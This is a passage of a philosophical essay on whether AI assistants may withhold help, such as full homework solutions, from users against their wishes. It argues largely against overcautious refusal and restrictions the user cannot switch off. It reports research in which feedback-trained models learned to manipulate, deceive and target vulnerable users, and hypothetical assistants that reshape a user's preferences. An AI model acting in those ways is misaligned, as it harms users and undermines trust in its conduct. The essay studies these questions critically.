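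| Persists after she insists | Permissible, because she still gains 2 | Wrong, unless there is a good reason not to give her a switch | Wrong, because she has refused |
| Hidden | Permissible, because she still gains 2 | Wrong, because she can neither object nor go elsewhere | Wrong, because she can't agree to what she doesn't know about |

A defender of the balancing account would say that the table makes the hidden version look better than it is. Users eventually find out about hidden settings and then distrust everything else the assistant tells them, including good advice. That is probably true, but it makes secrecy wrong only when users discover it. A perfectly hidden restriction would then be the best of the four versions, because nobody would ever switch it off.

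The contractualist verdict is less secure for the persistent version than for Mara's draft. Like Mara, Tess can object that nobody offered her a choice. But if she is certain to use a switch, her objection succeeds only if control over one evening is worth more to her than the 2 units she would give up. It may be, since an adult who has explained herself and gets the same hint again has reason to feel treated like a child. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from written principles, includes a sample principle that calls withholding help because a person can't handle it "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". Still, one evening of this is a small indignity, and a reader who cares mainly about prospects could fairly say that the 2 units outweigh it.

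There can also be good reasons not to give users the switch. In the tutor that withholds by default, only the instructor can unlock the solution. The component that sets the limit doesn't receive what the student writes, so nothing she writes can change it. This is easy to defend on a marked course, because the limit also protects other students' grades and a student who thinks it unreasonable can raise it with the instructor. An adult using the same software alone would have nobody to raise it with.

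Defenders of the consent account will disagree among themselves about defaults. Leaving a setting alone isn't the same as agreeing to it, and many people never read notices. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), on assistants with human-like manners, argues that even apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy, because warmth, framing and gentle repetition can lead a user to a decision without her noticing any pressure. So disclosure alone can't settle the matter. But an assistant has to start with some setting, and nobody asked Tess whether she wanted full solutions by default either. A developer who takes this worry seriously can ask every new user which setting she prefers.

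If the assistant can't ask, it can at least go by what most students want. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) reports a survey in which students said that when they were stuck they preferred hints that let them keep reasoning, and rarely wanted a direct answer. They most often favoured starting with small hints and extending them only as needed. This is good evidence for making hints the default, but poor evidence for overriding Tess's request, because she has said what she wants and, unlike someone filling in a questionnaire, is actually stuck.

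### A thousand users and an off switch

Developers set policies for many people at once. Suppose a developer gives hints to 1,000 users, with no way to turn them off. The hints impose a burden of 1 unit on each user. Later, 700 of them gain 3 units and the other 300 gain nothing. Before anyone knows who will benefit, each user's expected net gain is 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1 units. Afterwards, 700 users are 2 units better off and 300 are 1 unit worse off.

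On an ex ante view, nobody has a complaint, because the policy improved everybody's prospects. A simple ex post view also permits the policy, because each user it harms loses 1, while each user it helps would lose 2 without it. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time, so the verdict would be the same with 100 million users, even though the policy would leave 30 million of them worse off.

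Repetition makes more difference than the number of users. Suppose each user asks for ten solutions, and each refusal has its own 0.7 chance of paying off. A user loses overall only if three or fewer of the ten pay off, which will happen to about 11 users in 1,000. The policy then looks much like ordinary prudence, because nearly every user's larger gains outweigh their own small losses. But suppose the same 300 people gain nothing every time, because they already know the method and only want to check an answer, or because they learn better from worked examples. Each of them loses 10 units while each of the others gains 20. The figure of +1.1 was applied to these 300 only because nobody had asked why they wanted the solutions.

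Steuwer's objection about hidden traits is stronger here than in Mara's case, because users often know which group they belong to. An off switch lets them act on that knowledge, though some will use the switch badly.

| Who turns the hints off | Total gain | Users left worse off than without hints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody, because there is no switch | 1,100 | 300 |
| Exactly the 300 who would gain nothing | 1,400 | 0 |
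| 200 of those 300, and 100 of the 700 who would gain | 1,100 | 100 |
| Half of each group | 550 | 150 |
| 300 of the 700 who would gain, and nobody else | 500 | 300 |

Each user who would have gained loses 2 units by switching off, and each user who would have gained nothing saves 1. So the switch raises the total only if more than two users who would have gained nothing switch off for every one who would have gained. Anyone who judges by totals should therefore want to see how students behave before supporting a switch. If most of those who use it are tired students at midnight, the switch lowers the total.

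A contractualist looks at the complaints that remain. Without a switch, each of the 300 can complain that the developer put her evenings at risk when it could have asked her. With one, a user who leaves the hints on and gains nothing has taken that risk herself, though how far this weakens her complaint is disputed. As Voorhoeve describes Scanlon's view, a person has no valid complaint about a harm if she was given opportunities that generally lead people to avoid it. Voorhoeve thinks we should also ask how well placed she is, given how she tends to choose, to get the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones. On his view, a switch would do little for a student who doesn't know it exists because it is three menus deep, or for one who finds it easily but turns the hints off every night and regrets it every morning. *Harmful Choices* (2013) criticises both philosophers, and asks whether we should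 favour policies that offer choice even when people choose harmfully and aren't fully in control of how they choose.

For Tess's hints, the answer is probably yes, because the harm is a slightly worse mark and she can turn the hints back on tomorrow. Developers can also improve the switch without removing it, for instance by letting her set it on a Sunday afternoon for the week ahead.

### Which Tess should the assistant serve?

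Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, treat cases like this as a trade-off between a user's present and future selves. Alignment means getting AI systems to act on people's goals or values, and they add "socioaffective" because they are concerned with systems that people talk to for so long that those goals change. They ask whether an assistant should give a user what she wants now or challenge her when that would benefit her in the long term, and how it should weigh one against the other. They note that an assistant that does every task may only shallowly satisfy competence, the psychological need to master things. They suggest "friction by design", meaning barriers that nudge people away from AI help so that their abilities don't decline. An assistant might also use evidence and sound argument to help someone change her behaviour,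 "if this is sought by the user".

That condition protects Tess more than any discount rate could, because it leaves the decision to her. But Kirk and colleagues apply it to persuasion and not to friction, even though friction keeps something from her, while an argument she didn't ask for only takes her a minute to read.

Talk of earlier and later selves also adds little when the gap is three weeks. If Tess's psychological connection to herself fell by 20 per cent a year, the fastest rate considered for Mara, it would weaken by only about 1.3 per cent before the exam. The developer therefore doesn't have to protect the Tess who sits the exam from the Tess who asks for the solution, as if they were two people. She is making an ordinary decision about her own time, perhaps a bad one. Talk of separate selves would be more relevant to someone who has confided in a companion app every day for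 ten years.

The question is harder when the assistant can change what the user will later want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out this problem formally. In its first example, Alice asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to disregard this and order her fast food. It is unclear which request it should obey. In a second version, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

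Engineers usually model such choices as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system takes an action, the situation changes, and a reward function scores the result. Training pushes the system towards the highest total score. The standard model keeps the reward function fixed, but Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. They also let the system's actions alter θ. R(θ, t) is the score that a person in state θ gives to what happens at step t. A developer might then maximise any of several totals.

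- Initial reward, Σ R(θ₀, t), scores every step by the preferences she started with.
- Real-time reward, Σ R(θₜ, t), scores each step by her preferences at that step.
- Final reward, Σ R(θₙ, t), scores every step by the preferences she ends up with.

Real-time reward can favor changing a person against his initial wishes, even though it seems to respect what people want at the time. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob gives the first dose of conspiracy material −100, but once it has changed him he gives each further dose +100. Over any period longer than two steps, converting him produces the highest total.

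We can apply the same reasoning to Tess, using invented scores. The assistant could give her hints, give her solutions, or spend three weeks reassuring her that marks don't matter.

| What the assistant does | Tess tonight | Tess in three weeks, still caring about the exam | Tess in three weeks, reassured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives full solutions | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Gives hints | +1 | +1 | −1 |
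| Gives solutions and constant reassurance | −5 | −5 | +6 |

Going by Tess's initial preferences, the assistant should give her full solutions. Under final reward, solutions score −1 and hints +1, because in both cases she still cares about the exam when she looks back. Reassurance scores +6 because it changes her preferences so that she approves of it, which she otherwise would not. Carroll and colleagues call final reward a "carte blanche" for this kind of influence. They also observe that chatbots are usually trained in a similar way, since people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

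They propose a stricter rule, under which the system may act only in ways that every possible version of the user would rate at least as highly as its doing nothing. In the table, this rules out solutions, hints and reassurance, and leaves Tess with her textbook. If we don't count the reassured Tess, only hints pass, which looks like the right answer. But leaving her out requires judging that talking a student out of caring about her exam is an illegitimate way to change her mind, and we can't get that judgment from the numbers. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either rewards objectionable influence or is too cautious. They remain "cautiously optimistic" because people often help one another acceptably without any such theory.

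Training the assistant to consider only its next reply doesn't avoid the problem either. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait, which gets its reward in a single step, to show that short-sighted systems can also have an incentive to influence people badly. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that most current training is short-sighted because it relies on ratings given in the moment. They ask developers to state whose welfare a system is meant to promote, over what period and by which values, rather than replace users' immediate preferences with one fixed idea of their long-term good.

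*RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people to rate an assistant's help after a simulation has shown them how things turned out. This would help with a common mistake, in which Tess reads a solution, thinks she has understood it and finds in the exam that she hasn't. But hindsight corrects only mistaken predictions, and the reassured Tess predicted correctly but changed her mind about what matters. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that we have to understand why someone's preferences changed before we can tell whether the change is legitimate and the assistant should follow it. Freezing her preferences wouldn't solve the problem because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues, anchoring someone to her present values may keep her from the experiences through which people's values develop. If hints led Tess to enjoy mathematics, they would have influenced her too,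 but few people would object.

### Approval the assistant helped to produce

A developer might defend the persistent version by pointing out that nearly all its users later say they are glad of the hints. This defence faces a particular difficulty with AI assistants, because the assistant has been talking to the users throughout and may have shaped their judgement of it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a system that helps to construct preferences also helps to produce the signals developers optimise it for.

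This can happen without anyone intending it. After the exam, the assistant might congratulate Tess and mention that the hints seem to have helped. She can't check, because she will never sit the same exam after three weeks of getting solutions instead. Kirk and colleagues add that people who grow attached to an AI system may feel indebted to it or want to please it.

High average approval can also hide the fact that a system treats a few people very differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive for better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Vulnerable people may be harder to identify among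 real users, but in a policy for 1,000 people, 2 per cent would be 20 users, and their approval would raise the average.

A user's approval at the time still carries some weight. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' high ratings of potentially disempowering conversations may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If many people have a settled wish, rather than a passing impulse, to let somebody else decide certain things, an assistant that hands every decision back to them is resisting that wish.

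The best safeguard is a standard that the assistant did not help produce. Tess has one, because examiners who have never spoken to her assistant will mark her paper. A lonely man whose companion app rations its affection so that he will see more of his friends has no such clear standard. Anderson and colleagues recommend using established questionnaires to ask users who opt in how they are doing days or weeks later, but they concede that these follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy problems. Developers find it easiest to count how many people come back instead. Denton and colleagues report that companies whose algorithms recommend videos and posts did this when they began to optimise for "long-term value", and that this measure often missed harms such as addiction or even made them worse.

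### Where withholding is easier to defend

A developer whose assistant always gives the solution has also chosen how students will spend their study time, and the exam results in Bastani's trial suggest that this choice can harm them. *SafeTutors* (2026), a set of tests for AI tutors, accordingly counts giving students the answers as a risk to the learner.

Good tutors don't withhold answers indefinitely, though. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, an AI model for teaching. Students it had helped got the first question of the next unit right 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for students helped by human tutors alone. One of the supervising tutors described overriding the AI when students became frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question", which happened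 quite often. An adult using study mode alone has no tutor to override it for her, which is another reason to let her turn it off herself.

Withholding is also easier to defend when the user asked for it, as Alice did. Suppose Tess told the assistant in September not to give her solutions, whatever she said later. If she asks for one in November, refusing follows her instruction, which would be worthless if the assistant gave in at the first request. Yet she must be able to change her mind, since in September she was no better at judging what she would need in November than she is now. The assistant can respect both requests by reminding her of the first and giving her the solution if she still wants it in twenty minutes, by which time a passing temptation will often have gone. If the work is due in ten minutes, the assistant should probably give her the solution right away.

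Some people would go further and hold assistants to the standard of a fiduciary, someone who, like a lawyer, must put a client's interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) defends this idea and considers a user who asks for advice on the best vape. Critics expect that a fiduciary would refuse, because vaping is bad for the user. The paper replies that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority. That seems right, and it limits what loyalty can justify. A loyal doctor tells you plainly that you should stop smoking, but if you ask where to buy cigarettes, she doesn't pretend not to know.

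If Tess were thirteen, her insisting would carry less weight. Anderson and colleagues compare a trustworthy assistant to a parent who doesn't give in to every request for sweets. The comparison fits adults poorly, and Anderson and colleagues themselves propose something closer to a mentor whom one chooses and can leave. In their opt-in mode, the assistant gives its reasons for pushing back and the user can overrule it, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. The parent comparison does fit a child, but it supports the authority of her parents and teachers more than that of a software company. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define a person's flourishing, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. For a thirteen-year-old's homework, the people already responsible for her have the best claim,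 and a developer acts most defensibly when it gives them the controls.

A developer has some duties to children that don't depend on their parents' instructions, as the owner of a swimming pool has a duty to fence it. These duties are strongest where the danger is serious and the child is unlikely to see it. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that adolescents who confide only in chatbots can lose some of their sense of meaning and connection. That risk justifies limits on companion chat much better than a few marks in algebra justify limits on solutions. Hints that turn twenty minutes of homework into two hours also use up a child's free time, as Ivo's practice did, and Gheaus counted free time among the goods of childhood. Even if a child can't turn off a restriction, the developer can tell the child about it. Parents need to be told too, because they can't supervise a restriction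 they don't know about.

Emergencies provide the strongest case for refusing an adult. Suppose a man in a suicidal crisis asks for information that he could use to kill himself. He could lose everything, irreversibly, and the crisis may well pass. The assistant should refuse, say that it is refusing, and direct him to people who can help. His case resembles that of Tom, whose friends could hold him overnight, but refusing the man is easier to justify because nobody is restraining him. The developer is only declining to help him die, which needs much less justification than taking a year of Mara's life. Anderson and colleagues describe less sudden cases, reported elsewhere, in which users told an assistant that they were losing sleep and growing distressed, and it carried on as enthusiastically as before. They recommend that an assistant first nudge the user, then challenge them and, when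 the stakes are high, suggest outside support.

In other emergencies, withholding the answer does the harm. A girl is babysitting her brother when he swallows cleaning fluid, and the only assistant on her phone is locked into study mode. The assistant should tell her what to do straight away, whatever restrictions her mother or school has set.
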